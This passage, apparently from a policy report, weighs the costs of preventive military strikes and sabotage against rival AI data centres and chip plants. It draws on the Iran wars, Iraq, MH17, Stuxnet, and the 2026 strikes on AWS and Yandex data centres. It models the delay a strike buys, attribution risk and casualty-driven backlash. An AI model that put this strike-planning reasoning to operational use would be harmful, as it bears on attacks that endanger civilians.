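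Foreign governments were hardly harsher than they had been in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that many avoided commenting directly on the strikes but condemned Iran's retaliation, perhaps because they feared upsetting Trump. Australia and Canada openly supported the American strikes, while Russia and China criticised them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, condemned both the attack and Iran's response, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). The Security Council later passed a resolution condemning Iran's strikes on the Gulf states but none condemning the original attack, and the United States could have vetoed any such resolution. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, which campaigns against mass atrocities, accused Council members of double standards. Lawyers were blunter than diplomats, and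 Hamilton (2026), in *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran*, called the strikes an "unequivocal violation" of the UN Charter.

Allies did withhold some help. Spain refused to let American forces use the joint bases at Rota and Morón, and Trump threatened it with trade sanctions. Britain turned down a request to use its bases for the first attacks, then on 1 March let American forces use them for "defensive" strikes on Iranian capabilities. Saudi Arabia had closed its airspace to the attackers, but Iran struck it anyway.

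Iran then attacked American bases and Gulf cities, hit data centres in the region, and choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about 20 per cent of the world's oil. Its weakness in 2025 had seemed to rule out such a response. A truce on 7 April did not fully reopen the strait, and the United States began blockading Iranian ports that month. In June the two sides agreed on a framework for peace. Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026), in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz, sending oil prices tumbling*, reported thousands of deaths and noted that the agreement left the nuclear programme to later talks. According to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026), tankers sailed and Washington lifted its blockade on 18 June. Within three weeks the ceasefire had collapsed. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported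 that two major diplomatic efforts had failed to bring a lasting agreement by August.

In early December 2026 there was still no settlement. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that the restored American blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels, while Iran insisted the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions. Iran has not published the full list, but its officials' statements suggest it includes compensation, an end to sanctions and a guarantee against further attacks. The White House says the shipping lanes are open. The maritime analysts Kpler counted at least 19 attacks on ships in or near the strait in the first 27 days of November, and oil cost over 30 per cent more than before the war. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

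The nuclear problem that the attacks were meant to solve also remains. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported in November that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. In September, the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

### Why the second attack on Iran cost so much more

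Most of the harm in 2026 came from Iran, the target, rather than from governments punishing the attackers. No third country has imposed significant sanctions on the United States. By November the Pentagon put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion, and Iran's closure of the strait raised fuel prices nearly everywhere.

Third countries suffered a great deal. The press roundup *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Bahrain's economy is on course to shrink by 11.3 per cent in 2026, though it also says some measures of Gulf crude exports were back at pre-war levels by late November. The political consequences for Washington may take longer to appear. The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) concludes that Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in the American security guarantee by the end of June. Their trust matters a good deal because they host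 American bases and have been planning some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States.

The two wars are unusually easy to compare because the attackers and the target were the same. The 12-day campaign in 2025 delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months and brought the attackers almost no international costs, while the much larger war in 2026 caused no delay and brought high ones. The size and aims of the wars explain the difference better than success does, since outsiders disagreed from the start about whether the 2025 strikes had succeeded and treated the attackers mildly anyway. In 2025 Iran's leaders could accept a ceasefire and stay in power. In 2026 the attackers had killed the supreme leader and were calling for the government's overthrow, so his successors had much less reason to hold back.

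A second attack may also provoke harsher retaliation than the first. Iran warned the Americans before it retaliated in 2025, and it was bombed again within a year. A Chinese or American government that had already suffered one raid on its data centres and expected another might likewise conclude that restraint would not protect it.

### The weapons that Iraq did not have

Failing to find a threat ought to harm a government more than failing to destroy one, and Iraq is the clearest case. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the American search for weapons of mass destruction there, told the Senate that "we were almost all wrong". His successor, Charles Duelfer, reported that October that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. In 2005 a commission appointed by President Bush called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their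 pre-war judgements about these weapons. Britain's Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

Pew Research Center polls show that the share of people in other countries with a favourable view of the United States has shifted more than once.

| Country | 2002 | March 2003, just before or at the start of the war | May 2003, after Baghdad fell | March 2004, after Kay's testimony |
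|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 75% | 48% | 70% | 58% |
| Germany | 61% | 25% | 45% | 38% |

The biggest fall in goodwill came before anyone knew that the weapons were missing. A quick victory then won back much of it, which is about the best evidence there is that military success reduces reputational damage. Goodwill later fell again. The missing weapons and a growing insurgency probably both contributed, and the polls cannot separate their effects.

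Government actions changed less than public opinion. In June 2004, less than five months after Kay's testimony, the Security Council unanimously endorsed the new Iraqi interim government and the American-led force supporting it. No country demanded compensation from Washington for having been misled. Voters re-elected Bush in 2004 and Tony Blair in 2005.

The discovery that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons did more harm when leaders next needed people to believe them. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush declined because American agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Cheney, by then vice-president, wanted to attack and later blamed the Iraqi failure for his colleagues' reluctance. The intelligence on the reactor was good, and Israel bombed it alone.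 In 2013 David Cameron lost a parliamentary vote on military action in Syria.

This penalty seems to fade. Two decades after invading Iraq, the United States attacked Iran twice without showing that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and several allies that had read the inquiries into the Iraq war supported it or kept quiet. Perhaps they no longer held Iraq against Washington, or perhaps they did but thought saying so would do them too much harm.

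### What would count as success against an AI project

Success in bombing a reactor is hard to define, as the argument over Iran shows. In a strike on AI facilities, it could mean that the attack wrecked the building, that it delayed the rival's progress towards some dangerous capability, or that the danger never came. Satellites can confirm the wreckage, but the striker cares about the delay, which depends on what the rival has left after the strike.

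A trained model is a file that its owner can copy and store in several places, so it is harder to destroy than Iran's uranium, which could be in only one place at a time. Bombing a data centre after training would not destroy the model, but it would limit how many copies the rival could run and how much it could use them. If the bombing came before training finished, the rival would lose the work done since its last backup and the use of its chips.

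Chips are harder to replace than files, at least for some countries. Connor Martin points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that Yandex's supercomputers ran on American-designed processors that Russia will struggle to buy again. He expects Ukraine's strikes to set Russian AI back further but to have little effect on the global race, because Russia was already well behind. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, Amazon said most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. A rival with money, spare capacity and its own chip industry would recover more like Amazon's customers than like Yandex.

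Better software can also make up for lost hardware. Suppose a rival needs a certain amount of effective computing power to build a dangerous system, where effective computing power means its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year and a strike leaves the rival with a fraction f of its hardware, the strike delays it by

delay in years = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g)

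With algorithms improving threefold a year, destroying half the rival's hardware would delay it by about 7.6 months, and destroying nine-tenths would delay it by about 25 months. These figures are illustrative. Assuming that the rival replaces none of the hardware overstates the delay. Assuming that algorithms keep improving at the old pace understates it, because researchers need computing power to test ideas.

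Under the formula, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the damage, so a single raid small enough for other governments to tolerate would probably gain months. Gaining years would take destruction on a scale that looks like the start of a war, and the 2026 attack on Iran shows that such an attack can end differently from a limited raid.

A delay of a few months might still be all the striker wanted if the rival was about to pass a decisive point and the striker needed only a little longer to finish its own defences or negotiate a treaty. The striker's government would then call the raid a success, even though everyone else would see the rival back at work by the following year.

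### When nobody can see that a strike worked

Success can soften the reaction abroad only if other governments can recognise it. That is difficult because a preventive strike, at best, prevents something that might not have happened anyway.

Suppose foreign officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival was close to building a dangerous AI. The strike, if it was needed, had an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project. A few years pass and no such AI appears. That is what the officials would expect if the strike had worked, but they would expect it even more strongly if there had never been a danger. The chance that the rival had been close is now

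0.2 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.17

The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. A quiet outcome makes outsiders slightly less convinced that the strike was necessary. They would become more convinced only with other evidence, such as captured records, a defector or a similar system going wrong elsewhere.

Other evidence has vindicated past strikes. After the 1991 war, inspectors in Iraq found a bomb programme, which showed at least that Saddam had wanted a weapon. In Syria, inspectors found traces of uranium and could compare the building with known reactors. They would learn much less from the rubble of a data centre. The same machines can train both dangerous and harmless models, and the evidence of what they were training would be on storage drives that the attack might have destroyed. There is also no AI equivalent of the IAEA, and Iran's refusal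 to readmit inspectors suggests that a country whose data centre was attacked would not let them in.

Neither government's account of the damage would help much. The striker would have strong reasons to exaggerate it, as Trump did over Iran. The rival might understate it to look strong, or exaggerate it to win sympathy while secretly rebuilding. Even the striker might not know how much damage it had done. American agencies had satellites, informants and decades of experience with Iran's nuclear programme, yet they disagreed for months about the damage to sites whose locations they knew. Machines and uranium are also much easier to assess than a laboratory's unpublished ideas.

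Failure, however, would be obvious. If the rival announced a powerful new model six months after the raid, foreign governments could see without secret intelligence that the attack had not stopped it. Some might then accept that the striker had been right about how close the rival was, but they would still face both the AI and the damage from the strike. A government considering a raid should therefore expect little credit abroad if it works, and should put most of its effort into estimating what happens if it fails.

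## Deaths, secrecy and blame

A government has more control over how it attacks than over whether the attack works. It can choose a method likely to kill few people and try to hide its role. That role is harder to hide if people die, because foreign governments then have a stronger reason to find out who was responsible.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 above eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. In the four months since Russia had annexed Crimea, the European Union had imposed sanctions on individuals and a few firms but had avoided sanctions on whole sectors of Russia's economy. Its members agreed on sectoral sanctions twelve days after the crash and formally adopted them on 31 July.

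On 16 July, three months into the war and the day before the crash, the United States and the EU both announced new sanctions, but the EU was still holding back. The United States targeted Russian banks and energy companies for the first time. The EU only asked two European development banks to stop financing new projects in Russia, according to *Downing Flight MH17*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI. The EU had more to lose, since it did over ten times as much trade with Russia as the United States did, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Agrees to Economic Sanctions on Russia Over Ukraine* (2014).

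European governments then faced other pressures besides the deaths. The fighting had grown worse, and the EU's formal reason for the sanctions was Russia's support for the separatists. President Obama discussed wider sanctions with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy the day before the EU agreed on them. Members also limited their own costs by leaving out gas, on which many of them depended. The crash did not bring agreement at once. A few days after it, an analyst told Time that it had added urgency but changed nothing fundamental, because member states still had different interests. RUSI's *The Ball Back in Putin's Court* describes how EU foreign ministers at first made the wider sanctions depend on whether Russia cooperated with the crash investigation and stopped the flow of arms.

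The EU might have adopted similar sanctions later in the war, but it seems very unlikely that it would have done so in July without the crash. The Irish Times' *EU gets tougher with sanctions on Russia* notes that EU leaders had given only vague answers since March about what would trigger such measures, and credits the deaths of almost 200 Dutch people with changing opinion. By then the UN had counted more than 1,100 deaths in the fighting on the ground, which had not had the same effect. A strike on an AI facility that killed engineers from several countries could likewise anger governments that would otherwise stay out of the dispute.

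A similar number of deaths brought a very different response in July 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, apparently mistaking it for a fighter, and killed all 290 people on board. No government imposed sanctions on the United States, which paid the victims' families $61.8 million in a 1996 settlement. Most of the dead were Iranian, Iran had few allies, and the United States was as hard to sanction as it would later be over Iraq.

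### Public reactions to civilian deaths

Researchers have measured how civilian deaths affect support for an attack by randomly assigning people different versions of the same scenario, so that differences in the answers can be traced to the detail that changed. *Civilian casualties and public support for military action* (Johns and Davies, 2019) reports four such experiments, run in 2010 on 2,072 Americans and on British samples of 2,628 and 2,140 people.

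One of the experiments used a scenario that closely resembles a preventive strike. Johns and Davies asked people about air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, varying the predicted number of civilian deaths and whether the strikes would delay the programme by one year or ten. Support fell noticeably between 50 and 500 deaths, and again between 5,000 and 50,000. People were no more willing to accept deaths when the strikes promised the longer delay. But the effects were moderate, and many people still supported strikes that would kill thousands.

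*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a 2023 survey of 1,046 Americans about strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. Approval was 31.5 per cent when the strike would kill "some" people, 21.4 per cent when it would kill "many" and 16.3 per cent when it would kill "a massive amount". Approval was 26.5 per cent for a strike with a 95 per cent chance of success and 19.8 per cent for one with a 65 per cent chance. Respondents were 23 percentage points more likely to choose a less reliable strike that killed few people than a more reliable one that killed a great many.

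The same respondents approved most of cyberattacks, but rated them only 0.06 points above conventional strikes on a five-point scale, a gap too small to rule out chance. The gap was about 0.17 points when few people would die and almost zero when many would, although this change also fell just short of statistical significance.

These experiments asked people about attacks by their own country or its ally, but international costs depend on how people elsewhere react. *The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants* (Lupu and Wallace, 2024) surveyed more than 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and France about an imaginary civil war abroad. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was 0.55 to 0.60 for a side that obeyed the laws of war and 0.35 to 0.40 for a side that broke them.

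Support for a response changed much less. On a seven-point scale running from sanctions to aid, with 4 meaning no action, British support for helping the foreign government was about 5.0 if its forces obeyed the laws of war and 4.2 if they broke them. On average, respondents did not favour sanctions even against a government that broke the law. A raid by a great power might provoke stronger feelings than an unnamed civil war, but the result is a reason not to assume that disapproval leads to punishment.

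Sympathy also depends on who the victims are. In a survey of 2,020 Americans and four experiments, Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin (2024, *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement*) found that news of civilian deaths made Americans more willing to help a country at war, but only if the victims came from an allied country. In the survey, people who had heard most about civilian deaths in Ukraine were later about 0.2 points more supportive of American aid on a seven-point scale. Deaths in a Chinese data centre might therefore do little to turn Americans or their allies against a strike, while deaths in an American one would probably strengthen Western support for punishing the attacker.

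In a Cornell dissertation based on six experiments, Stephen Roblin found that Americans supported an attack most when civilian deaths were accidental, less when they were foreseeable and least when they were intentional, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*. Unlike Johns and Davies, he found that people objected somewhat less to deaths when the attack was effective. If a government bombed a building knowing that engineers were inside, it could say it didn't intend to kill them, but their deaths would still be foreseeable.

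### Who would be inside

A finished data centre needs few workers for its size. Meta said in December 2024 that its planned site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, one of the largest in the world, would need up to 5,000 workers during construction and about 500 once it was running. A chip plant needs far more permanent staff. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expected its first three plants in Arizona to create about 6,000 jobs, or roughly 2,000 each.

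Both kinds of site run day and night, so only part of the staff would be there at any one time. If a third were present, an attack would endanger about 170 people at the data centre and about 700 at one fab. In the Iran experiment, support dropped noticeably between 50 and 500 deaths, so an attack on a fab could easily kill enough people to reduce support. A preventive strike may aim to destroy a data centre before anyone can use it, but attacking one under construction might kill more people than attacking a finished one.

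A state could also try to kill a rival's AI researchers, as Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four scientists linked to Iran's programme, and Iran blamed Israel. After the fourth killing, the White House condemned the violence and denied any part in it. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's past nuclear weapons research. The EU called this "a criminal act", but no government imposed sanctions on Israel over any of the killings.

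Iran's reaction did more harm. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required uranium enrichment to 20 per cent and threatened to limit inspections, and Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021. The killings of scientists in June 2025 brought little extra criticism from Israel's friends. Three days after the killings began, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and the importance of protecting civilians, but did not mention the scientists.

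Killing AI engineers would probably provoke more anger than killing Iran's nuclear scientists did. The Iranians worked on a programme that many governments feared and the UN had placed under sanctions. Many AI engineers work for private companies whose products people use every day, and American laboratories employ many researchers born in China and India. Most lawyers consider research staff civilians, even if they work on weapons, so deliberately killing them would be hard to defend legally.

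### When a data centre is a lawful target

The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force at all. Once fighting starts, the law of armed conflict governs which targets it may hit and how, and it binds both sides, whoever started the war. A preventive strike could therefore hit a lawful target and still break the Charter.

After Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by the lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, examined how this law applies. A data centre is a civilian object, and nobody may target it unless it qualifies as a military objective. To qualify, it must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

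Klonowska and Schmitt think the first part of this test is fairly easy to meet, for example by a data centre that stores military intelligence or runs AI for the armed forces. But the required advantage must be concrete, not speculative, which is a serious problem for a preventive strike. A state that destroyed a data centre because the AI trained there might become a weapon in three years would have trouble showing a definite advantage. Planned military use can count, but the attacker must be nearly certain of it.

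Past training for a military model is not enough to make a data centre a lawful target either. The Intercept discusses an Amazon data centre in Indiana that Anthropic used in building Claude, an AI model that US forces reportedly used in the war with Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told the outlet that the lawfulness of a strike depends on what the site is being used for when the bomb hits. It could be a lawful target if it was then training the model for use in military operations.

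An attacker that is unsure must presume that the building is civilian. Iranian state television said that Iran struck the Amazon sites to identify their role in supporting the enemy, but Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker must establish this before it strikes. Even cloud companies may not know exactly which services a given data centre supports, according to León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague.

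Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. If such a building meets the test for a military objective, all of it becomes a lawful target. An attack is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, but lawyers disagree about whether harm to the building's civilian parts counts. Suppose a tenth of the servers process military intelligence and the rest hold a university's research. Under the American and Israeli view, the loss of the university's servers does not count, because they are part of a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does count, and that the attacker must use a less destructive method if one is feasible, such as disabling the military servers by a cyberattack.

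On either view, the attacker must consider nearby deaths and injuries, and any physical harm it can foresee from the loss of services, such as a hospital being unable to treat patients. Inconvenience alone does not count, so if people in Dubai cannot use their banking apps, this is legally irrelevant unless it leads to something like severe hunger, though their government may still be angry. Lawyers have not settled whether losing civilian data counts as damage to a civilian object.

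The country under attack must also take feasible steps to keep military systems away from civilian ones. South Korea, for example, has a separate defence data centre. A government that runs military AI on ordinary commercial servers gives an attacker a partial excuse, which some foreign governments might accept.

### What exposed saboteurs have paid

Stuxnet is the best-known test of whether governments tolerate cyber sabotage. Security researchers discovered the malware in 2010, after it had probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges. It killed nobody. In June 2012 *The New York Times* reported that Presidents Bush and Obama had ordered the operation, which the United States carried out with Israel. Neither country has officially admitted responsibility. In 2013 a group of legal experts convened by a NATO-backed research centre agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was a use of force,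 but no government imposed sanctions over it.

Stuxnet spread to about 100,000 computers but did almost no damage outside Iran's enrichment plant, so other countries had little to complain about. American officials believed Iran was behind later attacks that disrupted the websites of American banks and wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. The exposure of Stuxnet did not prevent Iran from signing a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers in 2015.

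Other cyberattacks have brought official accusations and some punishment.

| Attack | Harm | Time until an official accusation or sanctions | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine, 2017 | About $10 billion of damage worldwide | Eight months | US sanctions on Russian intelligence agencies and officers, and EU sanctions on a military unit in 2020 |
| Triton, malware found at a Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | Interfered with safety systems and shut down the plant | Three years | US sanctions on a Russian research institute |
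| Iranian attack on Albania, 2022 | Disrupted government services and destroyed data | Two months | Albania cut diplomatic relations, and the US sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry |

These consequences were mild compared with the measures that followed MH17. NotPetya disrupted companies in many countries, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk, but the Russian agencies that Washington punished were already under US sanctions. These cases fit Stokes's claim that cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. They give less support to the idea that governments regard such sabotage as normal, since Albania expelled Iran's diplomats over an attack that killed nobody and broke no machinery.

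Physical damage alone has not made the response much harsher. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, and American prosecutors did not charge Russian officers over it until October 2020. But none of these operations deprived a great power of a project it thought its security depended on. China or the United States could retaliate far more severely than these victims could, so the record probably makes an attack on their AI projects look safer than it would be.

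There is also little evidence about cyberattacks that kill, because confirmed deaths are rare. There is some evidence from older methods of sabotage. In October 2014 an explosion at an ammunition depot in Vrbětice, in the Czech Republic, killed two people. In April 2021, more than six years later, the Czech government blamed Russian military intelligence and expelled 18 Russian diplomats. Moscow denied responsibility, but the Czech government also excluded Russia's state nuclear company from bidding to build a reactor worth billions of euros.

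Secrecy therefore lowers the expected cost of sabotage without removing it. If q is the probability that other governments eventually hold the saboteur responsible, then

expected cost = q × (cost if blamed) + (1 − q) × (cost if only suspected)

Suppose blame would cost the saboteur $30 billion, suspicion alone would cost $2 billion, and q, the probability of blame, is 20 per cent. The expected cost is then $7.6 billion. If people died, investigators would try harder, which might raise q to 60 per cent, and foreign governments would be angrier, which might raise the cost of blame to $60 billion. The expected cost would then be $36.8 billion, almost five times as much. These figures are invented, but they show why an estimate that treats deaths and secrecy as unrelated is likely to be too low.

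Denial does not always delay punishment, either. On 21 July 2014 Russia joined a unanimous Security Council vote condemning the downing of MH17 and calling for an international investigation (Daily Sabah, 2014). The EU still agreed on its sanctions eight days later. European governments acted on intelligence and on what they already believed about Russia's role in the war, years before Dutch-led investigators announced in May 2018 that the missile had come from a Russian army brigade. In July 2015 Russia vetoed a proposed UN tribunal to try those responsible, which did not improve its position.

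Governments can also be slow to blame a friendly state. In September 2022 explosions ruptured the Nord Stream pipelines, built to carry Russian gas to Germany under the Baltic Sea. Danish and Swedish investigators closed their inquiries in 2024 without naming a culprit. German prosecutors pursued several Ukrainians, and Italian police arrested one of them in 2025, though Ukraine's government denied involvement. Germany kept sending Ukraine large quantities of weapons. It had strong reasons to keep helping Ukraine against Russia, and the explosions had killed nobody.

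## Damage to chip supply and cloud services in other countries

Even a strike that kills nobody can harm people in other countries. A targeted data centre may run the payment system of a bank in a neighbouring country, and a targeted chip factory may supply carmakers on several continents. Governments whose citizens lose money this way have a reason to punish the striker, but doing so would be expensive if they need its chips, cloud services or raw materials.

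The attacks of 2026 provide direct evidence on cloud services, the computing and storage that companies rent from firms such as Amazon. The evidence on chips is weaker. Ukraine has hit Russian microelectronics plants, but these mainly served Russia's arms industry, and nobody has attacked a chip factory that supplies the world market. Estimates for chips are therefore based on accidents, trade disputes and economic models.

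### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged a third site, in Bahrain. Payment, banking and consumer services failed in the Emirates and the wider region. In RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia describe the strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding judges the damage moderate but the disruption extensive.

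AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centres that are meant to fail independently, so that customers can keep running if one fails. The March strike disabled one zone in the Bahrain region, and the loss of a second in April took the whole region offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site too, and that Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed.

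On 15 September AWS told customers that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Work continued on the other two Emirati zones, and Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that AWS had begun advising customers to leave Bahrain after the first zone there was damaged, and that most had left by the time the second failed some weeks later. A surprise attack on several zones at once would not give customers time to leave.

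Iran probably meant to hurt outsiders. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it very unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings. They suggest Iran wanted to spoil the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, to learn about or disrupt enemy capabilities, and to make ordinary people feel the war. On 11 March an outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards listed 29 more technology sites in the region as targets, all belonging to American companies.

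Third parties condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states, but they had few further penalties to impose because Iran was already at war and under heavy sanctions. Harding wants Washington to declare that it will treat an attack on a critical American company's assets as an attack on the United States, and to respond to the first test of that policy "with decisive force". Under that policy, a state that bombed an American-owned cloud site anywhere in the world would risk war with the United States as well as a dispute with the host country.

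### The Emirates rethink their AI campus

The war also disrupted plans for one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. The Emirates had agreed to build a 5-gigawatt campus with American companies on a single site of about 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster that will draw 1 gigawatt. Its partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

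In September, six people told Reuters that the Emirates were quietly revising the design of an AI data centre project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. Officials were also considering air defences and underground halls. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or dates.

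The commercial effects are also unclear. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus, but Tom's Hardware cites a Wall Street Journal report that nobody had signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. The war may not be the reason, since large leases can take a long time to negotiate. Insurance for data centres in the region has become more expensive, as Connor Martin notes in a Council on Foreign Relations article, and no cloud company can promise customers that the attacks are over.

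The Emirates responded to the threat by spending more on protection and staying with their American partners. They had little alternative, because they had agreed to cut their AI ties with China in return for American chips. Daniel Benaim, a former US official, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had promoted themselves as safe havens. These states' losses are real, but they are not a penalty on Iran.

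The project also shows how a strike on one country's AI could become an attack on another country. If China wanted to stop an American company from training a model in Abu Dhabi by force, it would have to bomb the Emirates. The Emirates would then have its own claim under the UN Charter and its own reasons to retaliate. Companies that build abroad for cheap power and quick permits therefore increase the number of governments a striker would have to face. Russian data centres abroad would have the same effect, and The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* reports that Russian businesses are discussing putting them in countries that Moscow considers friendly.

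### Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres

Russia had damaged Ukrainian telecommunications for years, but in September 2026 it began to hit data centres in Kyiv systematically. An attack on 23 September disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. Moscow said two of the sites served Ukraine's Defence Ministry and security agencies. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target* reports that nobody could independently verify the claim, and that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the sites critical civilian infrastructure that people needed for air-raid alerts.

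The damage varied a good deal between companies. One provider, Utels, restored most customers within about two hours, while another temporarily lost nearly half its network (Antoniuk, 2026: *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). Datagroup lost no services when Russia hit its data centre on 25 September, because it ran everything from backup sites. Cosmonova had to shut down the next day, and several television channels went off air (Meduza, 2026: *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*). The difference was mostly due to preparation, which smaller providers often cannot afford.

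People outside Ukraine seem to have lost very little. The hosting company MiroHost lost its equipment in Ukraine, but 90 to 95 per cent of its customers used machines abroad. Western governments were already punishing Russia for the whole war, so it is impossible to tell how much of the punishment was for the data centre attacks. Ukraine responded by strengthening protection, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*, and then struck Russian data centres.

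### The Yandex strikes and Central Asia

Ukraine's strikes on Yandex in October are the best recent example of a war harming countries outside it. Drones hit three Yandex data centres in four nights, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Yandex reported no casualties. After the first strike, the websites of Russian Railways, a property company and a Moscow football club had problems. After the third, more than 80 Yandex services failed, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Yandex told cloud customers that its remaining capacity was unstable and advised them to use any other recovery plan they had, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026).

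On the morning of 11 October, people in Kazakhstan could not order taxis or meals through Yandex. Passengers rushed to a rival app, inDrive, where users said fares had risen to between two and a half and three times their usual level. A basic trip went from 900 tenge to 2,600, an increase of a few dollars. The Kazakh technology site Profit.kz also reports that the restaurant chain Dodo Pizza lost its website and app in Kazakhstan until the evening, after what the chain called a major failure at its cloud provider. Yandex services had similar problems in Belarus and Armenia. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, citing The Times of Central Asia, reports that Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan were also affected and that the region's total losses are unknown.

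Some Kazakh services were still failing after 36 hours, according to the Turkish news site Haberler in *Rusya'da İHA saldırısı sonrası Kazakistan'da Yandex Go aksaklığı 36 saattir sürüyor* ("Yandex Go disruption in Kazakhstan continues for 36 hours after drone attack in Russia"). Yandex's Kazakh branch did not confirm that the strike directly caused the failures, but said a fault in one country could spread to others because Yandex's servers work together across borders.

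Kazakhstan had tried to protect itself by keeping its citizens' personal data on servers inside the country. Those servers worked throughout, but the apps failed anyway because the software that plans routes and assigns drivers ran partly on machines elsewhere. Some customers in Bahrain found new servers but lost their data. To keep its cloud services running during a war between other countries, a government needs copies of the data abroad and enough computing power at home, which few small countries can afford.

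The Kazakh government did not treat the outage as a grievance against Ukraine. In the statement that Profit.kz quotes, the digital ministry discussed how reliable such platforms were, said it was working with Yandex on support, and asked other taxi and delivery companies to prepare for extra demand.

Larger losses have led to stronger protests. In November 2025 naval drones damaged the Russian terminal on the Black Sea that loads about 80 per cent of Kazakhstan's oil exports. Kazakhstan's foreign ministry formally protested to Ukraine and said the attack harmed relations between the two countries. Drone strikes on Russia's Orenburg gas plant also forced Kazakhstan to restrict its own production, according to its energy minister (cited in Kupbayeva, *How drone attacks on the Orenburg Gas Processing Plant affected Kazakhstan*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that after Ukraine's strikes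 led Russia to limit fuel exports in April 2026, petrol in Central Asia cost 15 to 25 per cent more in dollars than a year earlier.

Kazakhstan did not impose sanctions on Ukraine over any of this. The Times of Central Asia describes a policy of balanced relations with Moscow and Kyiv while seeking export routes that avoid the fighting. Kazakhstan may also have blamed Russia for starting the war, though it would not say so loudly because the two countries share a 7,600-kilometre border. A state that bombed a data centre in peacetime could not expect the same understanding, because it would have started the conflict itself.

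### What a large outage costs

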